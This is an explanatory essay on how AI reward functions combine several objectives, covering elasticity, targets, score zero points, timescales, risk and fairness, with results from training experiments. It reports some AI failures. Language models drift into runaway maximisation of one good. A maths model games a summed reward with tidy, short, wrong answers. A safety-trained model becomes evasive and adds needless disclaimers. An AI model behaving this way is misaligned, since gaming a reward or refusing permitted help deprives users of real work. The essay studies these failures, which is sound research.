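Thresholds also cause trouble for learning algorithms. The standard ones work backwards from the end of a task and assume that the best way to continue doesn't depend on what has already happened. This assumption fails if the threshold applies to the total over a whole run, since a driver who has already used up the permitted risk should continue more carefully than one who hasn't. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees for this reason, and reports that agents trained with them sometimes never reach their goal. It proposes several fixes and a new algorithm.

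Applying the threshold separately in each state is simpler but can let risks add up. Suppose a car may take any action that keeps its risk of crashing from then on to 1 per cent or less, assuming that it drives perfectly safely afterwards. If it took a 1 per cent risk at each of 50 junctions to save time, every decision would meet the threshold, but its total risk would be nearly 40 per cent. To prevent this, the algorithm has to count the risks that the car will take later.

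### When more is worse

All the rules so far treat more of a good as at least as good as less. This is wrong for food, sleep or room temperature. Biologists use the word homeostasis for the way in which a body keeps such quantities near a target, and Pihlakas argues that AI agents should have objectives of this kind, with penalties for both deficiency and excess. A simple reward function with targets t₁ and t₂ is

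R = −w₁(x₁ − t₁)² − w₂(x₂ − t₂)²

Suppose both targets are 100 and both weights are 1. Having 110 units of food and 110 of drink scores −200, the same as having 90 of each. Every CES function with positive weights gives 110 of each a higher score than 90 of each, so no choice of σ can reproduce this tie. The indifference curves are closed loops around the target. Someone with too much food and too little drink would need more drink to make up for even more food, so the marginal rate of substitution is negative there.

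Below both targets, this reward allows only a little substitution. A person who is 10 units short of both goods scores −200. Bringing drink up to its target would make up for losing about 4 more units of food, and no amount of drink could make up for more. Unlike in CES, the exchange rate depends on the shortfalls, not the amounts. Someone who is one unit short of food and ten short of drink gains ten times as much from a little more drink as from the same amount of food, whether the targets are 100 or 1,000.

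This penalty, like the squared penalty for safety violations described earlier, is flat close to the target, so an agent that also earns an ordinary reward for collecting money will always accept a small deviation to collect more. A small deviation does little harm for food, but for exposure to a poison a designer would want a penalty that is steep from the start.

A wrong target is worse than a wrong weight in an ordinary reward. If a designer sets a target of five hours a week with friends, the agent has a reason to prevent a sixth hour. Targets therefore suit goods that are harmful in excess, preferably with a wide range of amounts that carry no penalty. Pihlakas uses targets for bodily needs and diminishing returns for goods that people collect as means to other ends, such as money.

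Setting a target for a good removes the incentive to produce ever more of it, which should make extreme behaviour less attractive, but the agent still has an incentive to become more certain of hitting the target. An agent rewarded for having exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can raise its expected score by recounting them and guarding the bin more heavily. Its other objectives limit this only if counting and guarding use up something that those objectives reward.

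### Food, drink, gold and silver

Pihlakas built grid environments to test whether agents can handle such objectives. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid for 400 steps. In the fullest single-agent version, it has to keep its food and drink near their targets while collecting gold and silver, which have no upper limit but can have diminishing returns.

The study tested three standard learning algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network. Each of the nine combinations had 100 trials of about a million training steps. For comparison, the study included an agent that acted at random and one that followed simple hand-written rules. It also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini, with a single trial in each environment. The model learned only from the record of its earlier steps.

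| Task | Hand-written rules | Random actions | Trained agents, worst to best | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food, no limit | 19.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 |
| Keep food near target | 8.20 | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 |
| Keep food and drink near targets | 16.12 | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 |
| The same, and collect gold and silver | 16.82 | −176.47 | −183.42 to −173.47 | −167.60 |

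These scores come from maps that changed between episodes. On the gold and silver task, the best trained agent's score rose only to −166.37 when the map stayed the same.

The hand-written rules show that the tasks are easy for an agent that understands them. The trained agents' reward already penalised having too much or too little of a good, yet most did no better than chance once there was a target. So a reward of the right shape is not enough if the agent fails to learn from it. The scores don't show whether curved rewards work better than linear ones, because the study did not train agents on a linear version of the same task.

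They also provide almost no evidence of how the agents balanced gold against silver. The trained agents failed even when they had only one target to keep and nothing to balance. In the gold and silver task, penalties for food and drink far outweigh the rest of the score. GPT-4o-mini scored about 18 points higher with the metals than without them, probably because it collected some coins, but the total doesn't separate gold from silver. This was one trial of a small model from 2024, so it can't support any conclusion about language models in general.

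Averages can also hide rare failures. In some experiments, one learning algorithm did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent.

### Language models with two targets

A later study, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), removed the map. It gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku the current amounts and rewards as text and asked them to choose how much to consume or harvest at each step. Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps per task. Both mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near its target despite random fluctuations, so they could handle a simple target when they didn't have to navigate a map.

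With two targets, the models often began well and then started to maximise one of the quantities. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both within a few units of their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then went on consuming the second until it was 227 units too high. In another, it kept increasing its consumption, mostly by 5 units at a time, and ended almost 11,000 units above the target. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in their summary of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models usually did not recover after such a switch, though some trials went well to the end.

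These two targets were independent, so the models could have met both at once, and their failure didn't come from trading one good for the other at the wrong rate. Another task forced a trade-off between two goods with diminishing returns, because the models could harvest at most 10 units per step in total. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly for the first ten steps, then harvested only the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. If people valued the two goods by their geometric mean, this outcome would be worth 407 to them, while an even split would have been worth 615.

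Telling the models explicitly to balance the two goods helped but did not prevent all failures. With this hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one trial with 659 and 571 units of the two goods, while GPT-4o mini finished another with 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have caused the problem by adding up rewards linearly in training, since a linear sum often makes it optimal to pursue one objective alone. They also suggest that the models may have imitated their own recent actions. This would explain why failures began late and then persisted, even if the models had learned no particular exchange rate. They did not test these explanations against each other, and they report examples of failures but no overall failure rate. Both models are also much weaker than current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a further task with perfect complements, in which harvesting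 only one of the two goods would be worth almost nothing.

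## Reward scores as quantities: units, time and risk

In the tests with food and drink, the amounts come in units anyone can count, and zero means none. An economist's σ describes amounts of this kind, such as kilograms of bread or hours of free time. But in the scores that developers use to train language models, a zero for helpfulness doesn't mean an answer gives no help, and an 8 doesn't mean twice as much help as a 4. If a designer copies σ = 0.5 from a demand study into a formula for such scores, the agent may end up with preferences quite different from those in the study.

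Even with proper quantities, the designer has to decide whether to apply the formula to each moment, a whole run or the average of many runs, and whether to apply it to one person or several.

### Scores without a true zero

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

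Scores of 3 and 1 predict that people will choose the first answer 88 per cent of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore does not change how well the model fits the data, but the result of any non-linear transformation of the scores will depend on that constant.

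Ordinary training doesn't have this problem. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that, for the training objectives it studies, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The problem appears when a designer replaces a linear sum with, say, a geometric mean:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Geometric mean | Geometric mean after adding 10 to every score |
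|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 3 | 14.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Adding 10 to each score doesn't change how well the reward models fit people's comparisons, but it makes the agent prefer the lopsided answer. The shift has the same effect as using a Stone-Geary function with a minimum of −10 for each good. Measured in the original scores, σ near answer B rises from 1 to 3.5.

The rules discussed so far tolerate different changes to the scores. The table assumes that scores stay positive where a rule requires it:

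| Rule | Add 10 to both scores | Add 10 to one score | Double both scores | Double one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking | Ranking can change |
| Geometric mean (σ = 1) | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |
| CES with other positive, finite σ | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Minimum (σ = 0) | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
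| Log-sum-exp | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Only the linear sum is safe when each reward model has its own unknown constant, which is a good practical reason for its popularity.

The units of reward scores are also doubtful. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of one point means that people choose the better answer about 73 per cent of the time, so points measure how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99 per cent of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 60 per cent prefer one with wiser financial advice. The spelling mistake then lowers the score by 4.6 points, and the worse advice lowers it by 0.4.

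*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison data alone, however much is collected, cannot separate how much people value an answer from how closely they attended to it and what they choose by default. If people choose one answer 88 per cent of the time, its true advantage might be 2 points, 4 points if they only half noticed the advantage, or zero if they chose it out of habit.

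Some developers standardise the scores before combining them. *DARC* (2026), which uses several reward models, subtracts each model's average score for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The scores then have a similar spread, but a typical difference in tone counts as much as a typical difference in safety. Some of the standardised scores are also negative, so they can't be combined with a geometric mean.

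### Choosing a zero

One way to make a geometric mean work is to score the worst answer in a group as zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a system to arrange lists of recommended items, rescales each score so that the worst list in a group gets 0 and the best gets about 1. It then adds a small positive floor so one bad score doesn't make the whole reward zero.

With this method, the ranking of two answers can depend on what other answers are in the group. Suppose three answers have helpfulness and safety scores of (10, 4), (6, 7) and (5, 8). Without the floor, the rescaled scores are (1, 0), (0.2, 0.75) and (0, 1), so the second answer wins with a geometric mean of 0.39. If we add a fourth answer that nobody would choose, with scores of (5, 0), the first answer is no longer the least safe. Its rescaled safety score rises from 0 to 0.5, and it wins with 0.71 against 0.42 for the second.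 *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001) reports that Kenneth Arrow made a similar objection to adding up people's utilities after rescaling each from 0 to 1.

A fixed scale avoids this. *Grounding the Score* (2026) scores each step of a solution between −1 and 1, maps that range to positive numbers and takes the geometric mean over the steps. The zero point doesn't depend on which other solutions are in the group, but someone still has to decide that −1 is bad enough to count as zero.

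Wang and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers to estimate the score that 85 per cent of answers fall below. Subtracting the reference score removes the unknown constant, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. A probability has a true zero, so a geometric mean of several such probabilities makes sense. The log-sigmoid transformation in the next section uses this idea.

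A close parallel in bargaining theory is John Nash's solution, which multiplies together each party's gain over the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats this as a way to combine several rewards, and observes that designers have to specify the disagreement point but usually leave it implicit. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that the product also gives no guidance when an outcome is worse than that point for somebody.

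### Exponential aggregation

A designer who can't find a true zero for each score but can put the scores on a common scale could use

E = −(e^(−kr₁) + e^(−kr₂) + … + e^(−kr_n))

This ranks outcomes exactly as log-sum-exp does. Adding 10 to every score multiplies E by e^(−10k), which does not change the ranking. With or without the shift, the agent prefers the balanced answer B above at k = 0.5 and answer A at k = 0.1.

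Shifting the scores by different amounts changes how the formula trades them off. At k = 0.5, adding 10 to helpfulness alone has the same effect as dividing its weight by 148. The designer therefore still has to decide which level of helpfulness corresponds to which level of safety, for instance by subtracting a reference score from each.

Each extra point of difference between two scores multiplies their exchange rate by e^k. Answer A's scores are 8 points apart, so at k = 0.5 a very small gain in safety is worth about 55 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

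For goods that do have a true zero, we can convert k into an elasticity. When someone has an amount x of both goods,

σ = 1/(kx)

If people typically have 20 units of each good and a demand study gives a σ of 0.5, the designer would set k to 0.1. But that σ holds only around 20 units of each. At 2 units of each, the same k gives a σ of 5, so the goods become easier to substitute as people run short of both.

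Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, show how much this matters. They ask how far one person's income may fall if another's can rise without limit. The mathematics is the same for two goods with equal weights. The table shows the lowest level to which good 2 could fall if the agent could produce any amount of good 1:

| Starting amount of each good | Exponential, k = 1 | CES, σ = 0.5 |
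|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The exponential rule's limit of 0.69 units on any loss, described earlier, means that someone with 50 units of a good can lose only a small share of it, while someone with 0.5 can lose all of it. For someone who starts with 0.5 units of each good, having 1.55 units of good 1 makes up for having none of good 2. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage. It makes the exponential rule unsuitable for food, but it doesn't matter for scores whose zero has no meaning.

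### Balance at every moment or over a lifetime

Suppose the household robot described earlier works for two afternoons. On each it can cook ten meals, weed ten flower beds, or do four of each. The designer wants to use a geometric mean but has to choose when to apply it:

| Plan | Score each afternoon, then add | Add up the work, then score it |
|---|---|---|
| Cook one afternoon, weed the other | 0 + 0 = 0 | √(10 × 10) = 10 |
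| Do four of each on both | 4 + 4 = 8 | √(8 × 8) = 8 |

If each afternoon is scored separately, the robot has to balance the two goods every afternoon, whereas scoring the total lets it alternate between them, which gives the household more of both. Alternating makes sense for meals that go in the freezer, but not for water and sleep, because people can't store up a month's worth of either in a week.

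The first method also depends on how the designer divides up time. The robot might spend the first half of a balanced afternoon cooking and the second half weeding. If the designer scored each half separately, both halves would score zero. Someone training a chatbot faces the same choice between scoring each answer and scoring the whole conversation.

The second method causes the same trouble for learning algorithms as a threshold on the total over a whole run. Most of these algorithms score an action by adding its immediate reward to the expected total from the next state onwards. This calculation, based on the Bellman equation, leaves out rewards already earned. But the robot should weed if it has already cooked ten meals and cook if it has already weeded ten flower beds, even if the kitchen and garden look the same in both cases. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective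 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that this difficulty may be why researchers have concentrated on linear rewards.

The agent can get around this problem by keeping a running total of each good and treating the totals as part of the current state. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) then rewards each step by how much it raises the score of the totals. The robot earns nothing for ten meals, since it has weeded no beds, and earns 10 for the weeding that follows. These rewards add up to the final score, so ordinary algorithms work again, but the agent has many more states to learn about.

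Learning also depends on whether the curve is applied to individual rewards or to the agent's estimates of total future reward. One of Smith and colleagues' curves turns a penalty of size x into a penalty of e^x − 1. If it is applied to each reward separately, five penalties of 1 become a total penalty of 8.6, but a single penalty of 5 becomes 147. Smith and colleagues first applied their curves to the estimates of total future reward. When they applied them to individual rewards instead, the best curve lost its advantage over the threshold rule in the task with breakable bottles and did much worse than that rule in a task with doors.

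Some goods need attention on several timescales at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three employees who divide three toxic tasks among themselves each day for a month. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill, plus random variation. The penalty rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

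The most skilled employee gets about 17.5 a day from the worst task, which is safe by the daily standard but comes to 525 over 30 days. An agent trained on the daily curve mostly kept employees on the tasks that suited their skills. An agent trained on monthly totals rotated them and kept everyone's monthly total near 400, though some employees exceeded the daily limit at times. Mertens and colleagues also trained an agent on the product of the scores for the different timescales, and it mostly gave the worst task to the least skilled employee and protected the other two. Their example is deliberately simple, with three training runs per method, but it shows that multiplying scores across timescales doesn't guarantee balance between people.

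### The average outcome and the average score

A third possibility is to apply the curve to the average outcome of many runs. Suppose a medical assistant can recommend a treatment that gives 9 points of pain relief and 1 of mobility, one that gives 1 and 9, or one that gives 4 of each. It might also toss a coin between the two lopsided treatments. With a geometric mean, the results are:

| Recommendation | Score of the average outcome | Average score of the outcomes |
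|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the lopsided treatments | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 3 |
| Balanced treatment | 4 | 4 |

These values match an example by Kim and colleagues. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first column the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. The two are always equal with a linear sum.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the first when people care about the average over many runs and the second when they care about each run. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos a day, which would care about its average power use and delay. But a patient has the treatment only once, and the coin toss in the table leaves every patient with an outcome worth 3.

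A chatbot developer who averaged helpfulness and safety separately over all users, then combined the averages, could make the same mistake. The result might look balanced even if half the users got helpful but unsafe answers and the other half got safe but useless ones. Kim and colleagues' method allows one curve for each run and another for the averages, so a designer could discourage lopsided answers within a conversation while also monitoring the overall figures.

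### Making an agent cautious without changing σ

Economists can change a person's attitude to risk in a model without changing which combinations of goods the person considers equally good. Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman set out the method in 1974. It applies a second, outer function to the utility function, which here is the CES function U. Any increasing outer function leaves the ranking of sure outcomes unchanged, so σ stays the same. If the outer function also flattens out as U grows, the agent becomes more averse to risk.

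Suppose an agent faces an even chance of one unit of each of two goods or nine units of each. When the amounts are equal, U is that same amount whatever σ is, so the gamble is between a U of 1 and a U of 9:

| Reward | Certain amount of each good that is as good as the gamble | σ of the summed reward with the same caution |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | Infinite |
| √U | 4 | 2 |
| ln U | 3 | 1 |
| −1/U | 1.8 | 0.5 |

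The last column applies to sums of power utilities, where a single number sets both σ and caution. Lowering σ from 2 to 0.5 in such a sum also makes the agent more cautious, which the designer may not intend. Applying an outer function to U lets the designer choose the two separately.

A low σ alone doesn't stop an agent from gambling with all the goods at once. An agent that maximises the expected minimum of two goods would take this gamble over a certain 4.9 units of each, since both goods rise and fall together. A designer can't use shopping data to choose a row of the table, because people with the same indifference curves buy the same things with a known budget, however cautious they are.

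The two settings still interact in what the agent does. Suppose the household robot's battery is equally likely to last two hours or five. The robot must choose its cooking time before it knows which, and will spend the remaining time weeding. U is the geometric mean of the hours spent on each task. With U as its reward, the robot cooks for 1.43 hours. With ln U, it is more cautious and cooks for 1.25 hours. It spends less time on cooking, the task whose length is certain, to leave more time for weeding if the battery lasts only two hours.

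Mirman and Santugini (2011) prove in *On Risk Aversion, Classical Demand Theory, and KM Preferences* that this happens whenever income is uncertain and the person would want more of the sure good if they were richer. When the price of the other good is uncertain instead, the effect of caution can be positive or negative, depending on the income and substitution effects.

In *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, Epstein and Zin (1989) made a similar separation for consumption at different dates, where σ describes how willing someone is to consume less now and more later. But according to *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level*, one can't interpret the number that sets risk aversion in their model without knowing σ. A designer who takes that number from a finance study should therefore take the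 study's σ too.

### Several people

CES also appears in economics as a way of adding up people. Following Anthony Atkinson's work on inequality, Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, write the welfare of a group as

W = (u₁^ρ + u₂^ρ + … + u_n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where each u is one person's utility. At ρ = 1 this is the total, in the limit at zero it ranks outcomes by the product of the utilities, and as ρ goes to minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. The exponent here measures aversion to inequality between people, and says nothing about how well one good replaces another for any of them.

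For example, suppose an agent has ten left shoes and ten right shoes to share between two people who each value only complete pairs. Left and right shoes are perfect complements for both people, but an agent that maximises total utility is indifferent between giving them five pairs each and giving one of them all ten. If the agent is instead dividing ten bags of coffee from two brands that are perfect substitutes for both people, it will still give each person five bags if it maximises the lower of their two utilities. An agent that applied a low σ to a community's total food and total housing could leave half the people fed but homeless and the other half housed but hungry.

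Atkinson's measure usually appears with a coefficient η = 1 − ρ. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys that put η at 2.9 among students and 3.27 among people in Ontario. At η = 3, it's worth taking $8 from someone to give $1 to a person with half their income, at least for small amounts. The formula σ = 1/γ would convert a coefficient of 3 to 0.33, which is close to Comin and colleagues' estimates for broad categories of household spending, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support either number.

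People's answers may also depend on how the question is asked. Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest asking how much one person should have to lose so that another can gain without limit. If both start with equal incomes, a coefficient of 1 or less means the first person could lose everything. With a coefficient of 2, the first person would keep at least half of their income, and with 3, at least about 70 per cent. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect this question to lead people to higher coefficients, and note that applied studies often use 0.5 or 1.

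All of this requires utilities that are comparable between people. As d'Aspremont and Gevers explain, adding up utilities makes sense only if a unit means the same for everyone, and a minimum rule needs comparable levels. A reward model fitted to one person's choices provides neither. Nash's product needs only a disagreement point for each person, because multiplying someone's utility by a constant doesn't change the ranking. But the product does depend on how curved each person's utility is. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One person's utility is proportional to their share and the other's to the square root of their share, which makes the second person averse to risk. The product is highest when the second person gets a third of the pie, so a designer who curves someone's utility to represent their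 caution can also reduce that person's share.

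## Training experiments with non-linear reward combination

The examples so far assume that an agent finds whatever its reward ranks highest. But a language model in training learns by trial and error, so a reward that ranks the right answer first can still lead the model to a worse one, depending on which answers it tries and how the reward compares them.

### A rising reward and falling accuracy

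Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on 10,000 mathematics problems and added up three rewards. An answer earned one point for being correct, one for putting its reasoning and result between the required markers, and one for being no longer than 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length point shrank to zero as answers went from 2,800 to 3,000 tokens.

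Between the 35th and 40th training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in what a reward measures, but here each of the three rewards measured something the designers wanted.

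The sum ranked the best answer first. A correct, tidy and brief answer scored 3, and a tidy, brief, wrong one scored 2. But a correct answer that was badly formatted and too long scored only 1, so a model that couldn't yet meet all three criteria at once scored higher by sacrificing correctness.

The learning algorithm then made recovery difficult. The researchers used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem (eight in this case), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The model learns nothing about accuracy from a group with no correct answer. If all problems were equally hard, a group would contain at least one correct answer 91 per cent of the time at the earlier accuracy, but only 53 per cent of the time at the later one.

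Training with the same sum of rewards reduced accuracy less under other algorithms than under GRPO. The model Qwen3-4B averaged 55.9 per cent accuracy on three benchmarks before training. This fell to 37.5 per cent under GRPO, to 54.3 per cent under the older algorithm PPO, and to 52.5 per cent under GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them.

### Weights that change during training

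Yuan and colleagues kept the sum but recalculated its weights after every step. For each reward, their method keeps a running average and standard deviation of the model's scores and computes three factors:

shortfall = ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all the rewards − average of this one)))

variability = 1 + standard deviation / average

progress = ln(1 + e^(−5 × recent change in the average))

It multiplies the three factors together and scales the results so that the weights average one. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are correct, 95 per cent pass on format and 95 per cent pass on length, and none of these rates is changing:

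| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 2.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variability | 3.00 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Progress | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product of the three | 5.36 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Weight | 2.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A correct answer that fails on format and length now scores 2.78, and a wrong answer that succeeds on both scores 0.22. At any given step, the reward is still a linear sum with the same weights for every answer, but the weights change with the model's average scores. A CES function of those averages would give accuracy the same 25-fold advantage over format if σ were just under 0.5. The method therefore protects the average of each score, but a single answer can still make up for failing on one score by succeeding on another.

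The next table gives Qwen3-4B's results, averaged over the three benchmarks. The simpler adaptive method, an earlier one, gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved. The last three columns apply other CES rules to the same figures.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 25.6 |
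| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| Simpler adaptive weights | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues' weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 60.7 |

The new weights gave the highest accuracy. On AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks, accuracy was 32.0 per cent with the new weights and 6.8 per cent with fixed weights. But the format score was 42.7, compared to 93.4 with fixed weights, because hard problems need long reasoning and the model often reached the token limit before it finished.

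Yuan and colleagues report the plain average as the overall score, and by that measure their method did worse than fixed weights. It overtakes fixed weights at σ = 0.5, and it overtakes the simpler adaptive method only if σ is below about 0.22. Anyone who compares training methods on several scores therefore has to choose an elasticity, even if they only report an average. Accuracy alone may be the better measure for a mathematics model, since most users care about format only because it helps them find the answer.

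The results were less ambiguous on other tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from documents it had to cite, the adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.4 with fixed weights to 65.7, and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. They were meant to prevent failures like one described in the paper, in which a model cited the right source and wrote fluently about the Department of Trade and Industry but didn't give the correct answer, "Rob Davies", which was in the documents. On open-ended requests, the method gained only about half a point out of 100, probably because helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together.

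These results come mostly from single training runs. With two other parameter settings, the method left Qwen3-4B slightly less accurate than it was before training. Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent. Those weights give a correct answer that fails on format and length the same reward as a wrong answer that meets both criteria, so a heavier fixed weight on accuracy might have done better still.

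*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a task where models call software tools. Correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while format improved later. Their method weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its average. For a pass/fail reward with a low pass rate, that is roughly one over the square root of the pass rate, as in a CES function of the averages with σ = 2. With GRPO, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent and a larger one's from 36.3 to 36.4 per cent. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reweights rewards according to how close each is to saturation.

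### A transformation inspired by the Inada conditions

Maura-Rivero and colleagues changed the shape of the terms in the sum. Their transformation of a score r has a threshold τ, a penalty β below it and a curvature γ above it:

above the threshold: ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) if γ = 1

below the threshold: β(r − τ)

After trying several settings, the researchers chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, and applied the transformation only to harmlessness. The reward was helpfulness plus ln(1 + harmlessness) when harmlessness was positive, and helpfulness plus twice the harmlessness when it was negative.

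This reward allows more substitution than its inspiration suggests. Unlike a reward that meets the Inada conditions, it never makes a point of harmlessness worth more than two points of helpfulness. Below the threshold, the two are perfect substitutes at that rate, so ten extra points of helpfulness make up for a harmlessness score of −5. Above it, if we treat helpfulness x and harmlessness y as positive quantities,

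σ = 1 + 1/x + 1/y

This is 3 when both scores are 1, and 1.2 when both are 10. It is always above 1, so harmlessness is never an essential good. The rule is strict only at the threshold, where a point of harmlessness jumps from being worth one point of helpfulness to being worth two. An agent that can trade a point of harmlessness for between one and two points of helpfulness will stay exactly at the threshold.

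Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with this reward and with a plain sum, and had a larger model compare the answers. The table gives the transformed models' share of wins, leaving out ties:

| Penalty β | Curvature γ | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
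| 2 | 0 | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Removing the extra penalty below the threshold made the model so evasive that it nearly always lost comparisons on helpfulness. Removing the curvature above the threshold, which left a reward with only two straight segments, made much less difference. The model trained on the plain sum had faults too, such as adding needless disclaimers. For example, it said it was not a doctor when asked how to test a surge protector.

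However, the effect of removing the penalty is hard to explain. With β = 1 and γ = 1, an extra point of harmlessness adds no more to the reward than it would to the plain sum, and above the threshold it adds less, so this reward shouldn't make a model more evasive.

Another result in the paper's appendix casts doubt on the main finding. With γ = 0 and β = 1, the transformation only subtracts τ from the score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried this on helpfulness with τ = −3, which adds 3 to every answer's reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. The resulting model won 75 per cent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, the same rates as the model trained with the chosen transformation. The added constant may have changed the course of training, or the two runs may have differed by luck, but curvature can't explain this model's results because its helpfulness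 reward had none.

Other results were just as uneven. With no curvature and a threshold of zero, raising the penalty for harm from 2 to 3 reduced the share of harmlessness wins on validation data from 65 to 25 per cent. The study therefore provides little evidence that the shape of the reward caused the improvement. Testing this would require repeated runs at each setting.

### Rewards that act like a logical AND

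In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a log-sigmoid method that adds the logarithms of an answer's probabilities of beating the reference answers described earlier, so it ranks answers by the product of these probabilities. If people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, this product is the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

For example, suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each aim, and another has a 45 per cent chance on the first and 99 per cent on the second. Adding the raw scores gives both answers 4.4 points. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer ranks higher.

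This is a Cobb-Douglas function of the probabilities, but it limits substitution more than usual because a probability can't exceed 1. An answer that matches the reference on both aims has a product of 0.25. If its chance of being harmless enough falls below 0.25, no gain in helpfulness can bring the product back to that level.

Wang and colleagues tested the plain sum more fairly than most later studies did, by trying nine weights for it and reporting the best. They also compared the two rules without training, by drawing up to 191 answers from the same model and keeping the one with the highest combined score. The transformed reward more often selected answers above the original model's median on both aims, so part of its advantage came from how it ranks answers, regardless of its effect on learning. The logarithm helped only when they first subtracted the reference score. Without that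 step, a model trained for helpfulness did worse with the logarithm than with the raw reward.

The earlier grid experiments by Smith and colleagues were much simpler, but the researchers ran each condition 100 times for 5,000 episodes. In the bottle task, an agent carrying two bottles had a 10 per cent chance of dropping one at each step between the source and the destination, and each broken bottle lowered the safety score by 50 points.

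### Products and soft minimums in newer systems

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between sums and low-σ rules. Their model receives a molecule and has to improve its weak properties while keeping the others within narrow limits. They started from a model that already knew the task and continued its training with different ways of combining the property scores:

| Training | Molecules that succeed | Molecules that meet every target | Similarity to the original |
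|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, plain average | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| The same, with rescaled scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, plain average | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
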